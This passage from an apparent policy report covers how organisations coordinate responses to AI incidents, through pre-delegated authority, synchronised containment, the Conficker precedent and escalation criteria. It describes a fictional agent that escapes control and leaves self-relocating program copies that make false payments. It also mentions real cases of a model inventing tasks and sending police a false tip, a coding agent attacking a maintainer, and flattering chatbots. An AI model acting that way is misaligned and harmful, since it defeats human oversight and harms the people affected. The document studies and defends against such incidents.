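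No member then has a veto over what another member does with its own systems. The bank can hold payments and Alder can pause its agent without the other's consent. Each member can also refuse to act, since nobody in the coalition can compel it. A member that refuses should tell the coordinator immediately, so the others can find another way. If the provider had refused to isolate the program, for instance, the bank could have changed the credentials that connected the program to the payment system.

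### Acting first on what can be undone

How long to consult also depends on how bad a mistake would be. The table uses the original model, with ten members asked and delay costing $5 million an hour, and varies only the cost of a wrong decision.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Best number of replies to wait for | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | $1.0 million |
| $10 million | 3 | $8.5 million |
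| $100 million | 8 | $31.1 million |

Members should immediately take actions they can quickly reverse, since mistakes in these usually do little harm, and consult first on those they cannot undo. A reversible action can also give members time to consult. If a pause cuts the cost of delay from $5 million an hour to $0.5 million, the coalition can wait for all ten members before it makes the $100 million decision. Its expected cost then falls from $31.1 million to $13.7 million plus the cost of the pause.

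In practice, people on duty can act immediately only if they already have permission. Pre-delegated authority gives a named person or body permission, before an emergency, to take specified actions without further approval. Participants at NIST's May workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reported. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the hacking tests.

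On 15 May 2026 a reporter asked CISA about its cloud keys, which were in a public code repository. The agency had no plan for this kind of incident and had to write one while responding, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Replacing the keys took longer than CISA expected, partly because its systems connect to those of federal and industry partners. After a breach at another federal agency, CISA found that outdated, untested plans and unclear procedures had delayed outside help, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*. In both cases people had to work out procedures during the response, though neither case proves that pre-delegated authority would have prevented the delay.

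For the bank case, the permissions might look like this:

| Action | Who may take it without asking | What they must do first | Review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Alder's agent and similar ones | Alder's duty engineer | Save a copy of the agent's state, if this takes only minutes | After 4 hours |
| Suspend the leaked key | Birch's duty officer | Match the key's fingerprint | After 24 hours |
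| Cut the program off from the payment system | The cloud provider's duty engineer | Check the bank's list of services that would stop | After 2 hours |
| Hold the suspect payments | The bank's fraud desk | Match the payment references | Before the evening payment run |

The second column should name people by role, with deputies, and the permission should be in writing. The third column matters because few actions can be fully undone. The bank can release a held payment the next day, but a customer who needed it to buy a house may have lost the sale. Stopping an agent may erase the only record of what it was about to do. Changing a key can lock out partners whose systems still use the old one, so members need to list these connections before an emergency.

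Permission to stop an AI system should not include permission to restart it, because restarting too early can repeat the incident, whereas an unnecessary pause loses some working time. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends automatically shutting down the agent runs involved and pausing similar agents, but resuming only when leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance also advises organisations to document the recovery decision and the risk they accept.

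### Consent for what cannot be undone

Deleting the program would destroy evidence, and publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would give them to every attacker. Before taking such actions, members should get agreement from the organisations that would bear the loss or need the evidence, usually a much smaller group than the whole coalition. To delete the program, for example, the provider would need agreement from the bank, Alder and any investigators who have asked to examine it.

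Even a small group can fail to answer. If three organisations must agree and each has an 80% chance of being reachable within the hour, the chance of reaching all three is only 51%. The chance of reaching at least two is 90%. For emergencies with no reversible option, members could agree beforehand that two of the three are enough, provided one of them is the organisation that would suffer most from a mistake. This condition lowers the chance to 77%, still much better than the 51% when all three must agree.

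### Reviewing a fast decision

A quick decision needs a set review time, because the people who made it will be busy and may not want to reopen it. The coordinator should enter that time in the shared record with the decision. At the review, members check what the late replies have added and whether they would make the same choice now. This also gives a victim or foreign regulator who replied late a chance to correct a decision made without them. If a decisive fact arrives earlier, the coordinator should hold the review immediately.

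Members should agree in advance what happens if nobody is available for the review. For example, a leaked key should stay suspended, but a precaution that interrupts an essential service, such as wage payments, should lapse unless somebody renews it, because the people it harms may have no way to ask for it to be lifted.

### Who gave the coalition the right to decide?

A customer whose wages arrive late did not choose the coalition and may never hear of it. Critics could reasonably object that a private group should not make decisions that affect the public, however efficiently it makes them.

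Coalition members mostly use powers they already have. A bank, for example, can hold a suspicious payment under its own rules whether or not it belongs to a coalition. Outsiders could also challenge the coalition more easily if it published its rules before an incident and the reasons for its decisions afterwards. But some decisions move harm from one group of outsiders to another. For example, members might have to choose between delaying wages at the affected bank and letting the program spread to other banks. That choice belongs to a public authority with the legal power to make it, and the coalition should know beforehand which official to call. If members cannot reach the official, they should take the least harmful reversible precaution and keep calling.

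Critics can also object that large developers will dominate, because they have the most engineers, hold much of the evidence and can send people to every meeting. The government may not do much to limit their influence. In November 2026 Democrats accused the Trump administration of being too deferential to technology companies at times, Hindustan Times reported. The accusation is partisan, but a coalition that relies on officials to restrain its largest members should take it seriously.

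When the evidence indicates a 31% chance that Cedar, the small developer that uses the same test software as Alder, has lost control of an agent, Alder and Birch might propose that Cedar pause all its agents for a week. The proposal could be sincere, but it would also stop a competitor from operating. Mengesha notes that companies resist costly safety measures unless they see the rules as fair, technically justified and consistent across competitors. He also warns that regulated companies, or officials with their own interests, can capture the institutions that apply such rules.

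Several precautions would limit this danger. The coalition can apply the same written trigger to every developer, so that Alder would have to pause on the same evidence. Competitors can supply evidence about Cedar but should leave the recommendation to members that don't compete with it. The coordinator can publish how often it has asked each developer to pause, and for how long. For disputed technical questions, the coalition could adapt Mengesha's proposal for an independent panel with rotating membership to choose the scenarios that companies must plan for.

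Even with these precautions, members who know more will have an advantage. If only Alder's engineers understand how the test software failed, other members will tend to accept their account, whatever the voting rules. The coalition can reduce its dependence on them by paying for its own technical specialists, and tiered membership lets those specialists take part from the start. But the coalition would still need Alder's records, so a large developer could influence the decision by choosing what to hand over and when.

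## Acting at the same time

Members who have agreed on a plan can still ruin it by acting at the wrong moment. If one cloud provider isolates a program an hour before another isolates its copy, the second copy has an hour to move elsewhere. Decision synchronisation means arranging that separate organisations make compatible decisions and carry them out together or in an agreed order. The right timing depends on the action:

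- *Together.* Some actions work only if everyone takes them. A criminal who can misuse two companies' models loses little when one company suspends its service.
- *In order.* Switching off a machine erases its memory, so investigators need a copy first. A software maker should normally have a repair ready before it publishes a flaw.
- *Staggered.* Some precautions are harmless for one organisation but damaging if everyone takes them at once. One bank can leave the payment network for half an hour, but if every bank does, payments stop.

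### One night in the bank case

At 22:30 in the fictional bank case, two of the 30 other banks had not said whether Alder's agent had entered their systems. Suppose that by 00:30 each has found a copy of the agent's program, and the two copies are in accounts with different cloud providers. Unlike the program at the first bank, these copies signal to each other every minute. If one stops signalling, the other moves to a new account.

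| Time (UTC) | Action | Timing | Cost of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | Both cloud providers copy the machines' memory and logs | In order, before isolation | Investigators lose the record of what the program was doing |
| 02:00 | Both providers isolate the program | Together, within a minute | The surviving copy moves to an account nobody is watching |
| 03:00–06:30 | The other 28 banks leave the payment network to search again, four at a time for 30 minutes each | Staggered | Payments stop, and the backlog may overload the network when every bank returns |
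| 09:00 | The maker of the faulty test software sends its customers a repair | In order, before publication | Attackers learn of the flaw while Cedar and others still have it |
| 15:00 | The maker publishes the flaw, and the coalition publishes a statement | Together | The public hears conflicting accounts |

The 02:00 step needs the most preparation. Each provider confirms at 01:55 that its engineer is ready and has pre-delegated authority to act. If either isn't ready, the coordinator postpones the step to 02:15 for both. If one provider acts early by mistake, the other should act immediately. Waiting for the agreed time is safe only if both banks are holding their payments.

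The banks can't stagger the search by themselves, because each knows only its own plans. The operator of the payment network can see how many banks are connected, so it should set the rota.

### Blocking the Conficker worm

In 2009 organisations around the world had to take the same action every day for months in response to Conficker, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through Windows machines whose owners had not installed a recent security update. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, is the fullest account of the response.

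Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could predict the names and register them first.

At the start, one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Piscitello worked for ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system. An earlier attempt to stop another network of infected computers by registering domain names had failed after about two weeks for lack of money.

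Researchers, Microsoft, the FBI and ICANN met in Atlanta on 3 February 2009 with several registries, the organisations that manage domain endings such as .com and .org. The registries volunteered to block the domain names, and ICANN waived its fees. By 12 February, when the group announced itself, it had registered every name for the next ten days.

The author responded with new versions. Late in February, researchers found one that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, across about 110 endings (the Rendon Group also gives 116). Most of the endings belonged to individual countries. Their registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and were often subject to local law, SecurityWeek noted, so ICANN could only ask for their help, and it had less than three weeks to do so. Some registries wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast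 majority cooperated.

The Rendon Group reports that the registries blocked all the domain names on 1 April, which is hard to reconcile with its remark that blocking would have broken the law in a few countries. The malware's author made no serious attempt to send an update that day, so any names left unblocked did no harm.

On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register two other names, mostly through human error, and infected computers used them to upgrade to the new version. (The same account elsewhere gives the number of missed names as three.) In all, nearly a million computers upgraded. The new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other, which blocking names could not prevent. In early April the author used this feature to install fake antivirus software.

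The group also failed to clean the infected machines. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with older versions of it. Even so, nearly every member interviewed thought that the group had kept the worm's author from controlling these machines. That view is partly a self-assessment, because The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members and let core members review the draft. Nobody knows what the worm's author would have done without the group.

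Governments took part unevenly. The Chinese authorities agreed to block names as soon as a public holiday ended, and some analysts said they also took over names that already had owners without checking first. The United States government funded some of the research that explained how the worm worked, and police agencies followed the group's mailing lists. But most members who discussed the government's role said they sent it information and received none, and one overstated the problem by describing its contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Staff from the government's computer emergency team joined the list only in mid-March. President Obama later criticised the "disorganized response to Conficker", and members took this to mean the response of the federal agencies.

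Conficker shows that joint action gets harder as more organisations have to take part. If each registry independently had a 99% chance of blocking its whole list on a given day, eight registries would all succeed on 92% of days, but 110 would all succeed on only 33%. The worm's author could easily add domain names and endings, and each addition gave the defenders more work. Piscitello concluded that this kind of blocking does not scale.

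The damage from a missed name varies, however. Each computer with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so if it chose them at random, a single missed name would reach about 1% of those machines in a day. Computers with the older versions tried all 250 names on their list, so one missed name could reach all of those machines. A coalition with too few people to check everything should therefore start where one miss would reach the most machines.

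The case is a limited precedent for AI because a developer that suspends its model loses income and perhaps customers. A registry lost little by blocking the names, since most were random strings that nobody wanted.

### When nobody wants to suspend alone

Suppose criminals find a way to misuse both Alder's and Birch's models and use them to attack a cloud provider that both developers depend on. The attack stops if both developers suspend their services for a day, but if only one does, the criminals continue with the other model.

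In this invented case, a day's suspension costs a developer $2 million in sales. If the attack continues, it costs each developer $8 million. If one developer suspends alone, customers worth $3 million move to its competitor. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with Alder's result first.

| | Birch suspends | Birch keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Alder suspends | −2, −2 | −13, −5 |
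| Alder keeps running | −5, −13 | −8, −8 |

Each developer prefers to suspend if the other suspends, and to keep running if the other keeps running. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), in which neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. Both would rather lose $2 million than $8 million, but either may keep running if it doubts that the other will suspend.

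Alder also has to consider whether a joint suspension would work. Let *p* be the probability that Birch suspends, and *q* the probability that the attack stops if both do. Suspending is Alder's better choice when:

*p* × *q* × 8 > 2 + 3

The left side is the damage that Alder can expect to avoid by suspending. The right side is the $2 million in lost sales plus the $3 million in customers. Alder gives up the $3 million whatever Birch does, because it loses its own customers if Birch keeps running and passes up the chance to win Birch's if Birch suspends. Alder should suspend only if *p* × *q* is above 5/8, or 62.5%.

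If a joint suspension is certain to work, suspending is worthwhile for Alder only if it is at least 62.5% sure that Birch will suspend too. If a joint suspension has only a 50% chance of working, suspending is not worthwhile even if Alder is certain that Birch will suspend. Each developer would expect to lose $6 million if both suspended and $8 million if both ran, but only $5 million if it ran while the other suspended. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each developer does better by running whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both suspended.

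The coordinator can raise *p* with a conditional commitment. Alder promises to suspend at 14:00 if Birch confirms by 13:55 that it will too, and Birch promises the same. A shorter suspension would reduce the $2 million. The developers could also agree not to accept each other's customers that day, which would lower the threshold from 62.5% to 25%. But this option carries the most legal risk, because competition law forbids rivals from dividing up customers. The cloud provider could instead cut off both services at the same moment, if its contracts allow it.

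### Danger points that nobody can locate

Members may agree that a disaster is coming but not know how much joint effort would prevent it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

Each student could give the group up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip given earned each member €0.05. If the group fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, so the group's 100 cheap chips would usually not be enough. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding personal pledges.

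Some groups knew the exact threshold. The others knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold at random from that range after they had made their choices.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

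With a range of 145–155, the groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With a range of 140–160, every group suffered the loss.

A simple calculation predicts this sudden change. Suppose the rest of the group has done its share, and one student is deciding whether to add a last expensive chip. The chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. If the range is ten chips wide, the chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the student. If the range is twenty chips wide, it reduces the chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth only €0.75. The chip is worth exactly what it costs when the range is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, wide. With a narrower range, the students are in a coordination game. With a wider one, they are in a prisoners' dilemma, as Alder and Birch are when a joint suspension probably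 won't work.

Mengesha cites this study to show that cooperation collapses when people are uncertain about either where a danger point lies or what its consequences would be. The study supports only the claim about location. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, theory and earlier experiments suggest that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does not affect cooperation.

In a real emergency, better information may arrive partway through. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) simulated this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed over ten rounds. At first, some groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, a warning narrowed the range. Cooperation increased, though not reliably, when the warning put the threshold between $108 and $132, but a warning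 with a range of $84 to $156 did not help.

These numbers do not transfer to AI incidents. The players had equal resources, faced equal losses and knew the odds exactly. Companies differ from the players in all these respects, and they can also check what other companies do, deal with each other again and sue each other. An AI incident may also not have a single danger point.

The experiments give coordinators reason to doubt that a slightly better estimate will change anyone's behaviour. The coalition could instead choose a trigger that everyone can see, such as finding the same program in three companies' accounts, and agree to act when it occurs. A clear trigger makes members more confident that the others will act, which raises *p*. It doesn't change *q*, so they also need evidence that the joint action would work.

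*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that players achieved better results when they could communicate, but that communication did not sway those determined to let others contribute. Promises alone may likewise not be enough to get companies to act together.

### Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha wants organisations to exchange their plans before a crisis. He argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention. They set internal triggers for adding safeguards, but do little to show other organisations how a company would respond if prevention failed. In an emergency, organisations would therefore have the most important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason.

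He attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits from a good joint response, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost of doing so. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would maintain a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each relevant scenario in a standard format, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans and look for gaps and overlaps.

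Suppose that the scenario is the misuse of Alder's and Birch's models. An invented set of filings might look like this:

| Organisation | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Birch suspends its service | Suspend ours within 30 minutes |
| Birch | Alder suspends its service | Suspend ours within 30 minutes |
| Cloud provider | An attack comes from a customer's machine | Delete the machine within an hour |
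| Security agency | Three companies report the same attack | Request copies of the machines within a day |
| Ten infrastructure operators | The cloud provider fails | Move to the same backup provider |

Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but together they would fail. Alder and Birch would wait for each other indefinitely, the cloud provider would destroy the evidence before the agency asked for it, and the backup provider might collapse under ten new customers. Comparing the plans on paper would reveal all these problems before they did any damage.

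Organisations might still file impressive plans with the registry that they cannot or will not carry out, as Mengesha acknowledges. He would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. But a bond gives a company a reason to choose a trigger that will never occur, or to deny that the trigger has occurred. Triggers should therefore depend on something that another organisation can confirm, such as a notice from the cloud provider.

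Keeping the filings secret is a harder problem, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below a trigger or deliberately set one off to shut down a service. Conficker's author followed the defenders closely enough to adapt to them within weeks. Mengesha would let the public see the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. Attackers would still have reason to target the central store, so organisations should file only what their partners need to know and leave out how they detect an attack.

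Mengesha does not discuss competition law. If Alder and Birch can read each other's promises to suspend services, a regulator might treat this as an agreement between rivals to restrict what they sell. Each could instead file its plan separately with the authority, which would tell them only that their plans conflict. In a market with few developers, though, Alder could easily guess whose plan conflicts with its own. Until the law is clearer, the registry could start with plans to preserve evidence, cancel credentials and warn others, which carry far less legal risk than plans to suspend services.

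The next incident may also not match any of the scenarios. A library written in early 2026 would probably have omitted a model that sends the police a false murder tip while inventing tasks for itself. Mengesha warns that a library could be too narrow to include new risks that cut across several fields, or too broad for anyone to prepare properly. Organisations might also wrongly assume that their filed plans are sufficient preparation. He therefore recommends building regular reviews into the registry. Filing plans by action as well as by scenario would also help. A cloud provider could state how quickly it can preserve a machine's memory and whose permission it needs, whatever the cause of the emergency.

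Such filings would have helped against Conficker. Piscitello found that some of ICANN's contact details were wrong, and that some of the people it reached had no authority to act. Some registries could not block names without a court order, and even a day's delay mattered because the list of names changed daily. If registries had filed this information beforehand, ICANN could have started with the slowest ones.

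Mengesha thinks a basic registry needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. He calls the proposal tentative and reports no trial of it. The basic version would take little money or effort to try, and it would be useful even if only a few organisations took part. The case for rewards and bonds is weaker until someone has shown that filed plans predict what organisations do.

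### Joint public statements

Members also need to coordinate what they tell the public and when. The Conficker group had scheduled a joint announcement for 12 February 2009, but on 6 February a news site reported that two companies planned to register the worm's domain names. Some members accused others of taking credit for everyone's work. Microsoft asked the group to wait for the agreed date and held a call the day before to agree on the message.

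One member told The Rendon Group that public relations worked reasonably well until 12 March, when companies began to depart from the agreed points. Reporters then focused on 1 April as the day disaster would strike, although the working group had given them a factsheet saying that no major event was planned for that day. Members had worried that a quiet 1 April would make later warnings less credible.

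Parts of a joint statement can differ by audience. In the bank case, all members could publish the same few sentences of fact from the shared record, then each add instructions for its own audience. The bank could tell customers which payments will be late, and the maker of the test software could tell developers how to install the repair. If Alder announced that the incident was over while the bank was still searching its systems, customers would not know whom to believe.

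### Embargoes that leak or last too long

An embargo is an agreement to withhold information from the public until a set time, usually to give members time to prepare defences. It becomes harder to keep as more organisations join and more days pass. The table shows the probability that an embargo holds if each organisation has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the information each day.

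| Organisations that know | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 55% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% |

The real odds may be worse, since an outsider can also discover the secret independently. A coalition that has to tell 100 organisations should plan for a leak. Telling them in stages helps, starting with those that must build the repair, followed by those that only have to install it.

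A leak can do harm even if it reveals no technical details. Attackers learn that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, while most users still have no fix. Members who kept the secret may feel cheated and share less next time.

An embargo that lasts too long harms the people outside it, as it did the small cloud providers that learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws from the news. Suppose that 1,000 companies use the faulty test software. The maker privately reaches 600 of them in the first ten days, but only ten more a day after that. Extending the embargo by a week would protect 70 more companies and leave 330 unaware of the danger. If attackers might find the flaw in that week, the maker should probably publish it.

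Members should therefore agree at the start on what will end the embargo. It should end at the earliest of these events:

- The main users have installed the repair.
- Someone starts using the flaw in attacks.
- The information leaks.
- A fixed deadline passes.

The coalition should also write a short statement in advance in case of a leak. In the bank case, the maker sends out its repair at 09:00 and plans to publish the flaw at 15:00. If a news site reports the flaw at 11:00, customers already have the repair, so the maker can publish immediately. If the report appears at 08:00, the maker should tell customers how to disable the faulty feature without explaining how the flaw works, and send the repair as soon as it is ready.

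## Working across borders

A coalition has more trouble when its members answer to different governments. Suppose that, in the fictional bank case, Alder and the bank's cloud provider are in one country, Norland, and the bank is in another, Meria. The members now face four extra obstacles:

- *Secrecy law.* Norland may classify the flaw that let the agent escape, which would make it a crime for Alder to describe the flaw to the bank. Meria may forbid the bank to send customers' records abroad.
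- *Rival security interests.* Officials in Meria may suspect that Norland ordered the break-in. Officials in Norland may fear that Meria's hackers will use whatever Alder reveals.
- *Different definitions.* The same event may be a reportable AI incident in one country and not in the other.
- *No common authority.* Meria's bank regulator can question the bank, but it cannot demand Alder's transcript or order the cloud provider to isolate a machine.

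Even places with similar aims define AI incidents differently. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares how two laws treat causation. California's SB 53 requires AI to have contributed materially to the harm. The EU AI Act also accepts an indirect cause, and the EU's Code of Practice lets a developer report when the link is only reasonably likely. A developer could therefore have to report an event in the EU but not in California.

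Governments are also slow. Coordination between countries takes hours to days, as Gomez and colleagues note, but harmful content can spread much faster through a network of AI agents. Alder should therefore call the bank directly, as far as the law allows, while the two governments make contact.

### When an incident needs an international response

Gomez and most of her co-authors worked in a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. In their framework, assessors work through eight criteria in sequence to sort incidents into three groups. *Escalate* means that countries need to coordinate a response, *alert* means that they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means that no international response is necessary.

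| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard; doubtful cases stay in |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | The framework excludes no field itself, but leaves room for legal exclusions |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmation that the theft is contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? | If any answer is yes, escalate at once |
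| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
| 5 | Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Does containing the harm, or responding to its spread, require other countries? | If so, escalate; if reversible harm is spreading across borders but containing it needs no action abroad, alert |
| 7 | Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
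| 8 | Did a near-miss that could have been severe expose a weakness that other systems may share? | If so, alert; otherwise discard |

Criterion 3 applies even if no harm has occurred yet. It is based on the list of diseases that countries must always report to the World Health Organization (WHO), even if there is only one case. The paper justifies this exception when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them.

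The paper is inconsistent about criterion 5. Its flowchart escalates every severe incident, but another passage escalates them only if the harm spreads across borders. The narrower rule is better because other governments may have nothing to contribute if, for example, faulty software kills five people in a hospital and nobody uses it elsewhere.

For criterion 7, assessors ask whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and return society to its earlier condition. They may know the answer to the first question within hours and to the last only after years. The variable *D* measures how much nobody can restore, from 0 (nothing is lost for good) to 1 (everything is). It also appears in a rough formula for the total damage:

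*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

*C* is the cost per victim, *N* is the number of victims and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working state. Suppose 12 of the bank's customers each lose $100,000 and repairs cost $200,000. In the worst case, *D* is 1 and the damage is $1.4 million. If the receiving banks return eight of the payments, *D* falls to 1/3 and the damage falls to $600,000.

Assessors rarely know *D* at the start, so under the framework they should use the highest value consistent with the first reports. They can lower a high estimate the next day, but if they downgrade an incident too early, they may lose the chance to act.

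### Patterns of small incidents

Many small incidents with the same cause can add up to a serious one. Criterion 4 groups incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set number of days of each other:

| Shared cause | Example | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Two products use the same faulty model or component | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Different companion chatbots affect the same kind of user | About 60 days |
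| Capability | Models from different developers flatter users in the same harmful way | About 90 days |

Causes that take longer to recognise have longer windows. A single developer can usually match only technical causes, so matching the other two kinds requires a central body that has reports from several developers.

Short windows can miss slow patterns. If one faulty component causes an incident every 40 days, a 30-day window never groups them, and all nine in a year might stay below the threshold. The EU's rules for banks group related computer incidents over six months, which would group four or five of these together. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their windows can expire before evidence connects older incidents, and that the framework has no way to reopen them.

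Some harms have no clear beginning or end. The paper cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. If governments treated this as an incident, it would never end. The paper instead proposes agreeing on a normal rate and escalating when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. But developers do not yet measure these harms the same way, so nobody can set a common baseline.

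### What each organisation knows, and when

The criteria are useful only to someone who has the facts needed to apply them. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in those facts in nearly every case they tested.

| Point in the incident | Who holds the information | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Danger appears, before any harm | The developer, in its transcripts and safety tests | Whether anyone outside has acted on it |
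| Harm begins to spread | The developer or the platform running the agents; victims, in their own systems | The same fault in other companies or countries |
| Harm is visible | Police, hospitals, courts and journalists | The model's records, which could show AI's part in the harm |
| A pattern emerges | A central body, if developers send it comparable reports; intelligence services, for a state's campaign | Incidents that nobody has reported |

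Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue for mandatory reporting mainly because developers usually see the danger first but have the least incentive to report it. Developers' reports alone would not be enough, however. Investigators linked a series of Russian influence operations through intelligence work, journalism and outside audits, and three of the four incidents left no useful signal in any developer's systems. Gomez and Machado therefore recommend arranging in advance how to exchange information with the institutions that detect such campaigns.

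### How the criteria performed on ten cases

Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten real or alleged incidents.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by hackers linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted where AI models would learn from it |
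| Alert | An exposed database of AI agents' credentials; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada |

The authors chose the criteria and the cases and judged the results themselves, so the test cannot show how often the framework would be right. The five escalations are also not fully independent, because the planted disinformation was part of the Russian campaign.

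The framework also has weaknesses. At its peak, Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. According to one passage, the severity test caught this case, but the detailed assessment rates the combined harm at only level 3. The case escalated because the harm had reached at least twelve jurisdictions. The paper itself calls the severity test "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. The military case would have scored highest, but the paper rules it out of scope and suggests referring such cases to another body, even though the framework is described as excluding no field.

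### The bank case across a border

The framework gives different results for the bank in Meria as the evening goes on.

| Time (UTC) | What the members know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:30 | Alder has stopped the agent, which left an apparently inactive program; 12 false payments have gone out | Unclear |
| 18:45 | The program has created three more payment orders, and only the cloud provider in Norland can isolate it safely | Escalate |
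| 00:30 | Two more banks have found copies of the program, one of them in a third country | Escalate |

At 16:30, AI has clearly caused the incident, and no related case is known. The loss is probably too small to be severe. The first question in criterion 6 is whether two or more countries have suffered harm, not counting the country where the incident began. Only Meria has. The harm seems to have stopped spreading, and even if the bank never recovers some of the money, the consequences stay in Meria.

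Assessors could also disagree about whether this was a near miss. One could discard the case because the loss might not have been severe even if the 28 unsent payments had gone out. Another could argue that the agent might have disrupted the entire payment system, and send an alert because other developers use the same test software. A third might escalate immediately under criterion 3, because nobody can yet rule out that the program is another agent outside Alder's control.

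Two hours later, the harm is spreading again and Meria needs help from Norland, so criterion 6 clearly applies. But the program was just as dangerous at 16:30, when nobody understood it. The framework already uses worst-case assumptions about irreversible harm. It should also treat an unidentified program as uncontrolled until someone has examined it.

### Two older systems for warning other countries

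The framework helps someone decide to escalate, but escalating achieves little unless another government has agreed to receive the message. Treaties cover this in public health (the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005) and nuclear safety (the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident). Governments agreed the nuclear treaty within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which other countries discovered when a Swedish power station detected radioactivity two days after the explosion.

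| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any case of four listed diseases; otherwise, an event that meets at least two of four tests: serious impact, unusual nature, risk of international spread, risk of restrictions on travel or trade | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety |
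| Deadline | Assess within 48 hours, then notify within 24 hours | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
| Recipient | WHO, through a national office that it can reach at any time | Countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the IAEA itself |
| Record | Continuing reports on cases, deaths, laboratory results and control measures | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, likely course, measurements and protective measures, with updates |

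The health regulations have clearer triggers and deadlines, but the nuclear convention does more to warn neighbouring countries that must protect themselves. An AI agreement would need both strengths, because an AI agent may be inside another country's systems long before a 48-hour assessment ends.

A system for reporting incidents across borders needs a deadline for the recipient to decide what to do, as well as a deadline for reporting. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014, and the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that the outbreak was out of control. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. A faster reporting deadline would not have prevented this delay, because WHO had been notified months earlier.

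In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, but no country reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, and a later study pointed to the Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts in Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could also argue that the convention did not require it to report the release. Any treaty that lets the country responsible judge whether its accident matters to others has this weakness.

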